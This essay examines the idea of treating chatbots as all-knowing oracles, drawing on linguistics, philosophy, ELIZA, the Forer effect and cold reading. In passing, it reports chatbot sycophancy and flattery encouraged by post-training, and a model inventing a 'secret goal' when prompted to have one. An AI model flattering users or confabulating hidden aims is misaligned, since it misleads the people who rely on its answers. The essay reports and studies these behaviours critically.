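# Treating chatbots as oracles: the critiques, and the evidence on hidden knowledge in language models

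## What it means to treat a chatbot as an oracle

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer typed questions in fluent prose, and more than a billion people use them every month. Much of that use is mundane, such as help with code, emails and homework. But some people also adopt what is called the oracle framing. They consult a chatbot roughly as petitioners once consulted the priestess at Delphi, treating it as an all-knowing authority whose answer reveals something hidden and settles the question. Critics argue that users supply much of the meaning themselves, that fluent wording leads people to trust answers that haven't earned it, and that the hidden knowledge is often an illusion. They have a good deal of evidence, but not for every part of the complaint, because language models do contain an enormous amount of information and do not always state it.

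Bustle's *It's Not You, It's AI* describes one such consultation. A man named Ben spent nearly two months telling ChatGPT his doubts about his partner, Lindsey, including whether he was attracted to her and whether he loved her. Lindsey, who had thought their only problem was her three cats, found the conversation in the program's sidebar. She recalled that ChatGPT had told him, "From what you're sharing, you should consider ending the relationship."

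Other people ask for a revelation about themselves. In October 2024 the writer Tom Morgan suggested on X that users ask ChatGPT to draw on all their past conversations and tell them one thing they might not know about themselves. The post drew over 4 million views, according to Business Insider. TechRadar's *New ChatGPT prompt goes viral with Sam Altman’s approval* reported that Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, shared it with the words "love this".

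### How a chatbot produces an answer

Both replies come out of the same process. A language model starts as a predictor of text. In pre-training, developers run it over a vast amount of human writing and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or a piece of one) that actually came next. Some text is hard to predict without working something out. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, where a model needs the procedure for multiplying to continue the text correctly.

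To get a chatbot out of the predictor, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, put the user's message in the user's turn, and have the model continue the assistant's turn. The probability of a whole reply, with tokens w1 to wn, given an input x, is a product:

P(w1, …, wn | x) = P(w1 | x) × P(w2 | x, w1) × … × P(wn | x, w1, …, wn−1)

At each step the program draws one token at random, favoring the more likely ones, and adds it to the text. This process, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers on different tries. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, but truth affects the output indirectly, because accurate statements are common in the training text and because of what developers do next.

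Developers then post-train the model, adjusting it so that the assistant's replies come closer to what they want, partly by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. Marks and his co-authors, who work at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, propose that the model has already learned to simulate many sorts of people, and that post-training selects and refines one of these characters, a helpful and knowledgeable Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, developers selected the composed, well-informed voice that users hear, and the model will use it whether or not a particular answer is reliable. Rewarding answers that people like can also encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that an update earlier that year made the model too agreeable, and that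 the company withdrew it.

Current chatbots often do more before they reply. With web search, the program adds text from web pages to the input. With extended reasoning, the model first writes out intermediate working, then produces an answer based on both the working and the question. Either can greatly improve an answer when there is something to look up or work out. But neither would have shown ChatGPT how Lindsey saw the relationship, because it had only its training and one partner's long account of grievances to go on.

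*ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope* (Willison, 2024) shows that Morgan's prompt can produce a confident insight from almost no information about the user. Simon Willison, a programmer, usually kept ChatGPT's memory feature off, so when he ran the prompt, the program had only a few stored notes about him, which mentioned some open-source projects, some speaking and consulting, and a Mac. It still produced a paragraph on his "natural ability to create tools" that are robust and resourceful. The prompt implies that the model has been studying its user all along, but at the time ChatGPT could draw only on the current conversation, those notes and any standing instructions from the user. Willison allows that fuller, more personal notes might yield something better grounded, and his single trial cannot rule that out.

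### The three claims inside the oracle framing

People who attack or defend the oracle framing often have only part of it in mind. It is really three claims.

The coverage claim is that the chatbot knows everything, or so nearly everything that users need not ask whether it knows about a given topic. The hiddenness claim is that it holds truths it reveals only when asked the right question. Morgan's prompt and the longer prompts that circulate online rest on this idea. Daily Dot reported on a "God prompt" for self-discovery that struck some readers as astrology. Users in similar discussions credited ChatGPT with personal growth, and one rated it above five years of therapy. The authority claim is that the chatbot's answer settles the matter, so anyone who keeps arguing or deliberating is being unreasonable.

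A person can make one of these claims about a source without making the others. People expect an encyclopedia to have wide coverage but not hidden knowledge, and some look for hidden knowledge in a tarot deck, which has no coverage at all. So evidence against one claim may not count against the others. An invented citation is evidence against a model's coverage, but it doesn't show whether the model holds facts that it fails to state. Even a model that never got a fact wrong would have no obvious standing to decide whether Ben should leave.

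OpenAI itself rejects the claim that ChatGPT is an authority on questions like Ben's. In August 2025 it wrote that when a user asks something like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an ..." but should ask questions and help the user weigh pros and cons. OpenAI was describing a planned change that it had not yet released.

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) also concerns authority over personal matters. It sorts users' messages by what they ask the model to supply. "Does this text mean that she is upset?" counts as an oracle request because it asks for the interpretation itself, whereas "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" does not, because the user still has to choose. The paper argues that people who consulted older oracles benefited from the work of interpreting ambiguous answers, much as someone may learn from their disappointment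 at a coin flip which result they had wanted. A chatbot is available at any hour, gives specific and confident answers, and tends to favor what the user already thinks, so it may leave the user with much less of that work. Cheng and colleagues did not measure this harm, but they give it as their reason for counting oracle requests, which they found growing as a share of personal questions in donated chat histories.

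### Three kinds of hidden knowledge

The claim about hidden knowledge needs to be divided further, because "latent knowledge", the usual term for knowledge that a model is said to hold without stating it, can refer to three different things. A test for one does not test for the others.

Hidden knowledge can mean stored facts that the model does not state. Suppose a model was trained on a biography. It may correctly give the subject's birthplace when continuing the book's opening lines, yet name the wrong town when asked where the person was born. The model has stored the fact, in the sense that the right cue brings it out, but it fails at recall, the ability to produce the fact in answer to an ordinary question. Experimenters can study this fairly cleanly because they already have the right answer.

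Treating a chatbot as an oracle can also mean asking it for truths about the user or about the model itself. These replies usually can't be checked against a known answer. A user who asks for an unknown trait can judge the reply by little except whether it feels right. Claims about the model's own secrets are just as hard to check. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". That is a stock goal for dangerous machines in writing about AI, and they think it extremely implausible that post-training had instilled it. More likely, the model supplied a secret that suited an AI character. A prompt that presupposes a secret can produce one even if none exists.

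Finally, it can mean truths that nobody has written down. One example is a new mathematical proof whose steps follow from known results that no one has yet put together. A model might reach such a proof by reasoning from what it has, and people could check it line by line. Another example is whether Ben would be happier alone in five years, which depends on facts that no text contains and nobody has yet observed. Anyone who says that a chatbot can go beyond its training text ought to say which kind they mean.

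### How critics use the word "oracle"

Steven Novella, a neurologist at Yale who edits the site Science-Based Medicine, uses the phrase "the oracle problem" for people who treat a chatbot as "an unassailable oracle of definitive information". He lists it last, after invented facts and sycophancy, and thinks careful users can avoid much of the damage by asking for criticism and the other side's best case. His example is an email from Dana Ullman, an advocate of homeopathy, who challenged him to debate ChatGPT on how extremely diluted remedies could have biological effects. When Novella asked ChatGPT whether any homeopathic treatment works better than placebo, it replied that no pairing of a remedy with a condition had convincing, reproducible evidence. When he asked about the dilutions, it first answered yes "in a very limited sense", since tiny numbers of molecules can have effects, but then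 said that there was no convincing science for homeopathy's core claims.

Novella suspects that Ullman's prompts drew out Ullman's own views. Novella's two questions do not prove this, because the two men asked different things and nobody controlled for their chat histories. But a reader who wanted support for homeopathy could quote only the opening of the second reply. Somebody still has to judge what the whole answer means, even though treating the chatbot as an authority was supposed to make that unnecessary.

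*ChatGPT Is Not an Oracle* (Bocconi University, 2026) questions both the coverage and the authority of chatbots. The computing researcher Tanise Pagnan Ceron overheard a senior professional say that they had asked ChatGPT what other people meant by a term in a particular context. A friend of hers planned to have ChatGPT work out a diet for an aging dog, then ask Claude or DeepSeek to see whether the answers matched. Ceron objects that different companies train their models on much the same web pages, most of which nobody has checked, so the models tend to share their mistakes. If two models each err one time in ten, independently, both will be wrong one time in a hundred. But if they have learned the same errors from the same pages, both will be wrong one time in ten, and their agreement adds no evidence that an answer is right. Ceron rates paraphrasing and translation as generally low-risk,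 but advises checking facts and explanations against authoritative sources.

In *There is no oracle*, the philosophy writer Jared Henderson objects that people now use "the AI says" to end arguments. One of his examples is a CNN commentator who defended Joe Biden's pardon of his son with a list of precedents from ChatGPT. The list was wrong, and when challenged, the commentator replied, "Take it up with ChatGPT." Henderson contrasts this with Socrates, who heard that the Delphic oracle had said no one was wiser than him. Socrates treated even that answer as the start of an inquiry, and went looking for a wiser man in order to refute it.

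The word "oracle" also has two technical meanings that are separate from the one used here. In AI safety theory, an "oracle AI" is a system restricted to answering questions. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that solves a given problem in a single step.

### ELIZA and the illusion of understanding

People have had this worry for about as long as chatbots have existed. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he meant it as a platform for research on how people and machines converse and did not plan to invent the chatbot. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist.

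Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes the program's mechanism in full, and it was small. The program scanned a sentence for keywords, chose the one with the highest rank, split the sentence according to a template and put some of the pieces into a stock phrase. For "It seems that you hate me", the template looked for "you", then any words, then "me". The program kept the words in between and printed "What makes you think I hate you". It would do the same with any other verb. When it found no keyword, it replied with an empty remark or returned to something from earlier in the conversation. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

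Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without losing credibility. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum saw users project in the same way onto ELIZA, crediting it with background knowledge, insight and reasoning that they had supplied themselves. Some of his subjects were very hard to convince that they were not dealing with a human being. He wrote that ELIZA showed how easy it is to "create and maintain the illusion of understanding", and with it perhaps the illusion of credible judgment, and he saw "a certain danger" in this.

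In the same article he wrote that once people see how such a program works, "its magic crumbles away". But users went on attributing understanding, empathy and intention to ELIZA even after hearing how rudimentary it was, as the writer Kelli María Korducki recounts. The habit of reading more understanding into a computer's output than the program could possess is now called the ELIZA effect. Users may help sustain the illusion rather than simply being deceived. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularized the term, noticed that many avoided questions that would make the program talk nonsense.

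It is less clear why this tendency is so persistent. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) suggest that people are quick to detect minds in general and that conversation is an especially strong cue. They cite an experiment in which infants of about a year old watched an adult chat with a furry box that beeped back in turn. When the box then swiveled, the infants looked where it was facing, as they would follow a person's gaze. In another study, adults looked for other beings in a virtual forest that contained none. People who had been told that an encounter was 95% likely thought they saw more beings than people who had been told 5%. Neither experiment involved a chatbot, so applying the findings to ChatGPT is conjecture, though reasonable, because ChatGPT takes turns far better than the box did and many of its users arrive expecting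 to find someone there.

ELIZA contained almost no information about the world and discarded nearly everything its users typed, so any insight they came away with was their own. A present-day model has learned from a large part of what people have written, and it can use whatever the user has told it. When Ben or one of Morgan's readers finds an answer revealing, projection is no longer the only possible explanation.

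## Arguments that a language model is not a source of knowledge

Several linguists and philosophers deny that today's language models are sources of knowledge, despite how much text the models have learned from. Some of their arguments imply that models will make mistakes, so a more accurate model is evidence against those arguments. Other arguments would apply even to a model that made no mistakes. Critics often combine the two kinds, as two of them did in a dispute over web search that began before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

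### Google researchers' proposal to replace search results

A conventional search engine keeps an index of the words in each document, uses it to find candidates for a query, and ranks them for the user to choose from. In *Rethinking Search* (2021), Metzler, Tay and colleagues at Google Research asked whether a language model could replace all of this. They thought that people with a question would rather consult an expert than sort through a ranked list. Their proposed model would absorb a whole collection of documents during training, then answer questions directly, combining material from many documents and citing them as a good Wikipedia article does.

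"Rethinking Search" did not consider the language models of the day good enough for the system it proposed. It called them "dilettantes" and said they had no true understanding of the world, tended to invent things and could not point to the documents behind a statement. The proposed system would be a "domain expert", meaning that its answers would be as good as a human expert's, whether or not it understood them. A note on the first page says the paper is a research proposal, not a plan for any Google product.

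In *Situating Search* (2022), Chirag Shah and Emily Bender replied to this proposal and to two systems that Google had announced in 2021. Shah is an information scientist and Bender a linguist, both at the University of Washington. They objected on technical grounds that language models cannot do what the proposal asks, and on conceptual grounds that a machine for giving expert answers is the wrong thing to build. They considered the conceptual objection more important, and noted that Metzler and colleagues cited no evidence that anyone had asked for such a system.

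### Can a model learn meaning from text?

The technical objection rests on an argument by Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning. They define meaning as a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that e can evoke. Someone who says "Open the window!" has an intent that concerns an actual window, and a listener understands the words by working back from e to i. A further relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, the part that stays the same from one use to the next. The argument then runs:

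1. M and C both connect expressions to things outside language.
2. A system can learn such connections only if its training data contain some sign of them.
3. A language model's training data consist of expressions alone.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

They illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that after similar messages, and A takes it as a meaningful comment. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and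 the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

If the story is right, a system trained on text will fail at practical questions. When Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a model from 2019, its output was "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots handle such questions easily. Shah and Bender went further and said that language models don't reason, and get sums right only when they happen to put together suitable strings from their training data. AI systems have since found new mathematical proofs that computers have checked step by step, which is very hard to explain in that way. Bender uses the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that stitches bits of text together without reference to meaning. In *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, Bender (2024) still told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a chatbot's output is correct, "this is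 just by chance". But if a model gets most questions of some kind right because it learned from mostly accurate text, its correct answers aren't due to chance in the ordinary sense.

These successes refute the prediction but don't show exactly where the argument fails. Step 3 is one weak point, because Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, whereas developers now also train chatbots on people's ratings, and often on images. Step 2 is also open to question. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained only on Java code, with no examples of what the programs do when they run. Real training text includes tutorials that print a program next to its output, so it contains some signs of what programs mean, though it is harder to say how far this applies to the word "coconut".

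Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, rejects the parrot description in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025). He would judge competence by use, as people do with a five-year-old who speaks well but can't diagram a sentence. In an informal experiment, GPT-5 did as well as adults at writing grammatical sentences that meant nothing (one from the experiment was "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins"). This counts somewhat against the idea that models handle only form, because the task is to keep the grammar while removing the meaning. Models that had only been pre-trained struggled with it, although Lupyan credits them with "enormous latent knowledge" of language and the world.

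Lupyan also asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users could all be "credulous dolts". This point is weaker, since ELIZA impressed people despite being a very simple program. Someone can also use language perfectly well and still be a poor source on medicine or law.

### Tacit knowledge

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), Céline Budding, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, asks more directly whether a model can know that Paris is the capital of France. A database knows this explicitly if it contains a statement of the fact and looks it up. A program merely conforms to the fact if its answers fit, however it produces them. Budding argues that language models can have something between the two, which the philosopher Martin Davies in 1990 called tacit knowledge. Some internal structure corresponds to the fact and causes the right answers, but nobody can simply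 read the fact off the system.

Davies set three conditions for this:

- The system's inputs and outputs must stand for something, as words do.
- A common internal mechanism must lie behind all the answers that depend on the same fact. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" must lead to "Paris" by the same route, not through separately memorized sentences.
- Inputs with similar meanings must share some property that sends them to that mechanism.

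Davies thought neural networks would fail the last condition, because a network represents "coffee" a little differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding relaxes the condition so that the representations only have to be close together.

The main evidence is an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a fact inside GPT-J, an early model. They disrupted the model's activations until it gave the wrong answer, then restored them bit by bit to see which ones brought the right answer back. After locating the fact, they changed the model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such edits usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly did not affect unrelated facts. If the model had memorized each sentence separately, changing one should not have changed its paraphrases.

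Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so the method may not reveal where a fact is stored. Philosophers also disagree over whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge, which is usually thought to require justified true belief. The edited model illustrates this difficulty, because the structure that had held a truth now held a falsehood. The experiment suggests that a model holds at least some latent knowledge, here meaning stored facts, in an organized form, but it does not show that any particular answer is true.

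### Text without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a chatbot's output has no literal meaning, however true it looks. They hold that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions. Because the argument rests on intentions, making models more accurate would not refute it.

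To show why intentions matter, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that a woman named Sita sees something in a window, takes it for an animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a sports bat and assumes she means that. They expect most people to agree that Sita has said something false, which suggests that her intention fixes what "bat" means, even when all her listeners read it differently. They extend this to every word, because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, and something has to determine which one the speaker is using. The intention can be implicit, as long as Sita's thought about an animal leads her to say the words.

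Their case that models lack such intentions is less convincing. They point out that the software that splits text into tokens relies on how often strings of letters occur, not on what they mean, and that the same kind of network can process protein sequences. They also say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true of the initial vector, but the network then adjusts it to fit the surrounding words, as it does with "coffee". This undercuts their claim that the model's internal states don't distinguish between the two kinds of bat, though it doesn't show that the model has intentions.

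Other philosophers reply that speakers can borrow meaning from their community. In an example from Mandelkern and Linzen, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim she is still talking about Peano. A model trained on text by people who use the name might refer to him in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. The question is then whether a model can have even this slight intention, and Mandelkern and Linzen see no clear argument either way.

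Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots. They compare the output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. The ant has said nothing, but a passerby naturally reads the trail as if a competent speaker had written it. They call what the passerby reads into it "ersatz meaning". Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot produces "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." The user takes "bat" to mean the animal, since the sentence would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false, and comes to believe that some mammals can fly. That belief is true because there are flying mammals, whether or not anyone meant the sentence.

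They leave open how such a belief could amount to knowledge. If the chatbot has asserted nothing, the user has not learned it from testimony. A thermometer may be a better comparison. It asserts nothing either, but people can learn the temperature from it because it has a record of accuracy. On that view, accuracy matters a great deal to users even if the output is meaningless. Interpretation matters too. The question about flying mammals leaves only one sensible reading of "bat", whereas someone who asks about their own character and gets "You are holding something back" has to decide what the "something" is.

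### Text without regard for truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argue that ChatGPT's output is bullshit, including the parts that are correct. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished liars, who want to hide the truth, from bullshitters, who don't care what it is. They count anything produced without regard for truth as bullshit, and they argue that this includes a language model's output because the model is built to produce text that reads as if a person had written it, not to represent the world. They dislike calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations" because the word suggests that the system normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it, whereas they think the same process produces both its true and false statements.

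In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, but less sure about the hard kind. Their published *Correction* keeps the statement that they are not confident that chatbots have any intentions at all.

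More accurate answers would not refute the charge that chatbots produce bullshit. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post about the argument, quotes Frankfurt's remark that bullshit "need not be false". A better reply might be that developers can design a model to follow the truth by rewarding it for correct answers, and not just for answers that people like, at least on questions where they can check. Hicks and colleagues also wrote that attempts to fix the problem by connecting chatbots to databases and search engines had failed, but that claim was about the systems of the time and need not hold for better ones.

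*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, an online reply, objects that Frankfurt's concept does not fit a system that is not an agent. Soft bullshit seems to avoid this objection because it requires no intention to mislead. But indifference alone is too common to be much of a fault. A thermometer is indifferent to the temperature, and people rely on it because its makers built it to track the temperature. A more useful question would be what a chatbot's makers built it to track, and how well they succeeded.

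### What accurate answers can cost the user

Shah and Bender's conceptual objection is that a system that gives people a single, finished answer serves them badly, even if the answer is right. They argue that people who search often also need to work out what to ask, see what sources exist and judge which ones to trust, and a single answer leaves out the material they need for this. In the Harvey Mudd talk, Bender applied this objection to an imaginary searchbot that was correct 100% of the time.

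Some of their examples are mistakes that a better system would avoid. In 2021 Google answered the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. It should have challenged the idea that there is an ugliest language. In *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), Shah and Bender describe a Google summary of advice about seizures. The summary listed things to do, but the original page had listed them under "Do not".

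A correct answer can still leave out information a searcher needs. Someone who searches for "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" may find government offices, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies. An answer that named one good charity would not show the other options or teach the person to recognize a predatory company next time. Bender told UW News about looking for a 24-hour nurse line for a friend in March 2020. Google displayed a number for the University of Washington, and Bender passed it on. After a long hold, the friend reached a nurse who could not help because the friend was on the wrong medical plan. The number seems to have been genuine, but a person might have asked about the plan first, and a list of links would have made it easy to see that there were several nurse lines.

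Shah and Bender argue in *Envisioning Information Access Systems* that a little effort, which they call friction, helps people question what they find and rethink what they were asking. They also worry that prejudice in the training text, which readers can recognize as somebody's opinion on a web page, may seem to come from "an omniscient and impartial machine" when it appears in a chatbot's answer. That description is close to the oracle framing.

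How much people lose by relying on a chatbot depends on what they would have done otherwise. Shah and Bender judged how well a chatbot would serve several types of search, but they did not observe users. Shah told UW News that most people don't know how to do their own research, and that for them it means clicking on things that confirm their biases. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* also cites a study of 89 adults in which a conversational agent guided people's health searches. With its help, 33% of those with low health literacy found a clinical trial that met certain criteria, while none did with an ordinary search engine alone.

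A chatbot can also ask which medical plan the user has, or list several organizations with links. Shah and Bender accept that showing the source documents reduces the risk somewhat, though they say it would take user studies to find out how often people check them. Designers could therefore answer much of this objection without making the model more accurate.

Bender also suggested that a chatbot with 95% accuracy could be more dangerous than one that gets only half its answers right, presumably because people stop checking. Bender gave no further figures, but in 1,000 answers the better system would make 50 mistakes and the worse one 500. If users caught 98% of the worse system's mistakes but only half of the better one's, they would miss 10 from the worse system and 25 from the better one, and Bender would be right. But if they missed even a fifth of the worse system's mistakes, 100 would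 get through, twice as many as the better system makes in total. So the claim holds only if people are extremely careful with the worse system and much less careful with the better one.

### AI as Oracle in science

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and M. J. Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, raise a similar worry about experts. They examined publications on how AI could improve research and found four visions of AI. "AI as Oracle" would search, evaluate and summarize more literature than anyone could read, and suggest new hypotheses. "AI as Surrogate" would generate data, for instance by standing in for human participants. "AI as Quant" would analyze data too large or complex for people, and "AI as Arbiter" would review papers and predict which findings will replicate. Supporters of the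 Oracle hope that it will be less biased than human readers and will reveal "hidden connections between findings", which would be truths that nobody has yet written down.

Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists will trust tools that seem to overcome human limits, and that people who rely on a trusted source easily mistake its knowledge for their own. As more researchers adopt the same tools, they may also come to ask the same kinds of questions from the same point of view. Science could then produce more results while scientists understand less, and three illusions might keep them from noticing.

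The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. A scientist who uses AI to predict a phenomenon with 97% accuracy might assume that they understand it. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well said that they understood it better too, although they had no basis for this. Other studies found that people overestimated their knowledge after searching the internet, or after answering test questions with an AI's help.

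The illusion of exploratory breadth is researchers' belief that they are exploring every testable hypothesis, when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. Something similar happened when online studies became popular in social science, and researchers relied more on what people reported about themselves and less on observing their behavior. The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no standpoint, or can represent every standpoint, when it reflects its developers and its training data.

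Messeri and Crockett expect the illusions to persist, and perhaps get worse, as models improve. None of the illusions depends on the tool making a mistake, so a scientist could get only true answers from an Oracle and still overestimate how well they understand the subject. The more capable and humanlike a tool becomes, the more readily scientists will trust it, hand work over to it and choose questions that suit it. They do not oppose all use of AI in research, and think the risks may be low for routine tasks and for work that researchers could do themselves.

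The evidence for these illusions is uneven. Experiments support the illusion of explanatory depth, though several of them concern internet searches or other people's expertise rather than chatbots. Claims about the other two are mostly predictions, which Messeri and Crockett support with analogies and research on the value of diverse teams. Better tools might help. A model that explained its results well could deepen a scientist's understanding, and one that could test more kinds of hypotheses would narrow the gap that creates the illusion of breadth. But scientists can still have a correct answer without understanding it, since a computer can confirm an AI's proof before any mathematician understands why the theorem is true.

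## The comparison with psychics and diviners

People can also feel enlightened by an answer that contains no information about them. Psychics and fortune-tellers depend on this, and several critics think chatbots benefit from it too. This comparison mostly concerns hidden knowledge of the user, since clients expect a psychic to know about them.

### Forer's classroom experiment

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer recalls a nightclub graphologist who offered to read his handwriting. The graphologist thought his work was scientific because his clients confirmed his readings. Forer replied that a psychologist could get the same confirmation blindfolded, and an experiment on his introductory psychology class supported his claim.

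Forer gave 39 students a questionnaire on topics such as hobbies, reading and ambitions, and promised each of them a short personality sketch. A week later every student received a typed page with their name on it and 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Every page had the same statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book. Forer used a quiz that day as an excuse to space the students two seats apart, so that nobody could read a neighbor's page.

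The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for an average of 4.26. On average they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. They also rated the questionnaire, and all but one gave it a 4 or a 5, although the sketches were not based on it. One student marked only five statements as true and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the questionnaire a 4.

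The tendency to judge a statement accurate because it feels personally relevant is now called subjective validation. A statement that sounds personal but fits almost everyone is called a Barnum statement, after the showman P. T. Barnum, or a Forer statement. Forer pointed out that nearly everyone has nearly every trait to some degree. A sentence that names a trait but not its strength will therefore be true of most readers.

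How much a student should learn from recognizing themselves in a statement depends on a ratio:

P(student accepts it | written for that student) ÷ P(student accepts it | written for nobody in particular)

In Forer's class, 38 of 39 students accepted the "critical of yourself" statement. That makes the denominator 0.97, so the ratio cannot exceed 1.03 and a hit means almost nothing. Only 12 accepted "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic," so the ratio for that statement could reach 3.25 and a hit might be informative.

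Forer did not give anyone a sketch based on their real answers, so he could not show whether a genuine description would have scored higher. He did show that a horoscope can score more than 4 out of 5. The effect also occurs when the supposed expert is a computer. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, participants received identical vague reports, supposedly from an algorithm, and rated its accuracy at 6.71 on average on a scale from 1 to 9. According to research by Corentin Gonthier and Noémylle Thomassin (2025), described in The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test*, people have not become warier since the 1940s.

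### Cold reading

Forer's students read a fixed text. A psychic can also watch the client and adjust, a practice known as cold reading. Besides Barnum statements such as "You tend to be hard on yourself," cold readers use several other devices:

- A rainbow ruse credits the client with a trait and its opposite, as in "You're a very calm person, but if provoked you can get very angry."
- A vanishing negative is a question that counts as a hit whatever the answer. If the psychic asks "You don't play the piano?" and the client doesn't, the psychic says "I didn't think so." If the client does, the psychic says "That's what I thought."
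- Shotgunning means making many guesses quickly. A psychic who mentions a bad knee, a lost ring, a man called John and a delayed trip needs only one of them to be right, because the client will tend to forget the others.

18Forty's *AI Knows You Better Than You Think. That's a Problem* summarizes a 1977 article on cold reading by the psychologist Ray Hyman. Hyman thought these devices exploit a process that people need for ordinary conversation. Listeners always use what they know to fill in what a speaker leaves out, and they do so even when the speaker has nothing to convey. A psychic therefore only has to make a reading plausible, and the client will fill in the rest.

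### Bjarnason's six stages

*The LLMentalist Effect* (2023), an essay by the software writer Baldur Bjarnason, compares chatbots to psychics. Bjarnason wanted to explain why so many people thought language models were intelligent, and concluded that the intelligence was in the user's mind. The essay divides a psychic's con into six stages and matches each with a stage in using a chatbot.

| Stage | With a psychic | With a chatbot |
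|---|---|---|
| 1. The audience selects itself | Believers come, and most skeptics stay away | Enthusiasts use chatbots more than skeptics do |
| 2. The scene | Staff research the audience, which expects the "spirits" to be hard to hear | Hype leads users to expect intelligence, and talk of "early days" and "hallucinations" excuses errors |
| 3. Narrowing down | The psychic makes a statement that probably fits someone in one part of the room | The user types a prompt, and some users stay to converse |
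| 4. The test | Someone reacts, and the psychic tries out a burst of questions on them | The user sees the replies as specific and intelligent |
| 5. The loop | The psychic keeps making likely guesses, based on earlier answers | The user keeps asking, and finds each likely reply convincing |
| 6. Conviction | The client believes in the psychic's powers | The user believes that the chatbot thinks |

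Bjarnason doubts that anyone designed chatbots to work like psychics. Psychics can fool themselves as well, and the essay quotes the story of an astrologer who delighted a client with a horoscope and later realized he had cast it completely wrong. The astrologer had become a skilled cold reader without knowing it.

Bjarnason suggests that developers might have done the same through post-training, in which a second model learns from people's rankings and then scores the chatbot's answers. He suspects that raters rarely have the time or expertise to check facts, so they judge answers by tone and structure. Training would then reward whatever sounds accurate, including Barnum statements and shotgunning.

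Some indirect evidence supports this. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), Lee, Amores and colleagues had 238 people fill in sham astrology and personality assessments and play an investment game. The participants then read predictions about their future investing, supposedly from AI, astrology and personality psychology. The researchers had fixed the predictions in advance and decided at random who would get flattering ones. Lee's thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), reports that people rated flattering predictions 36% more valid and 42% more personalized than unflattering ones. If paid raters react the same way, flattery will earn higher rankings. OpenAI's admission that an update made ChatGPT too agreeable is also consistent with this.

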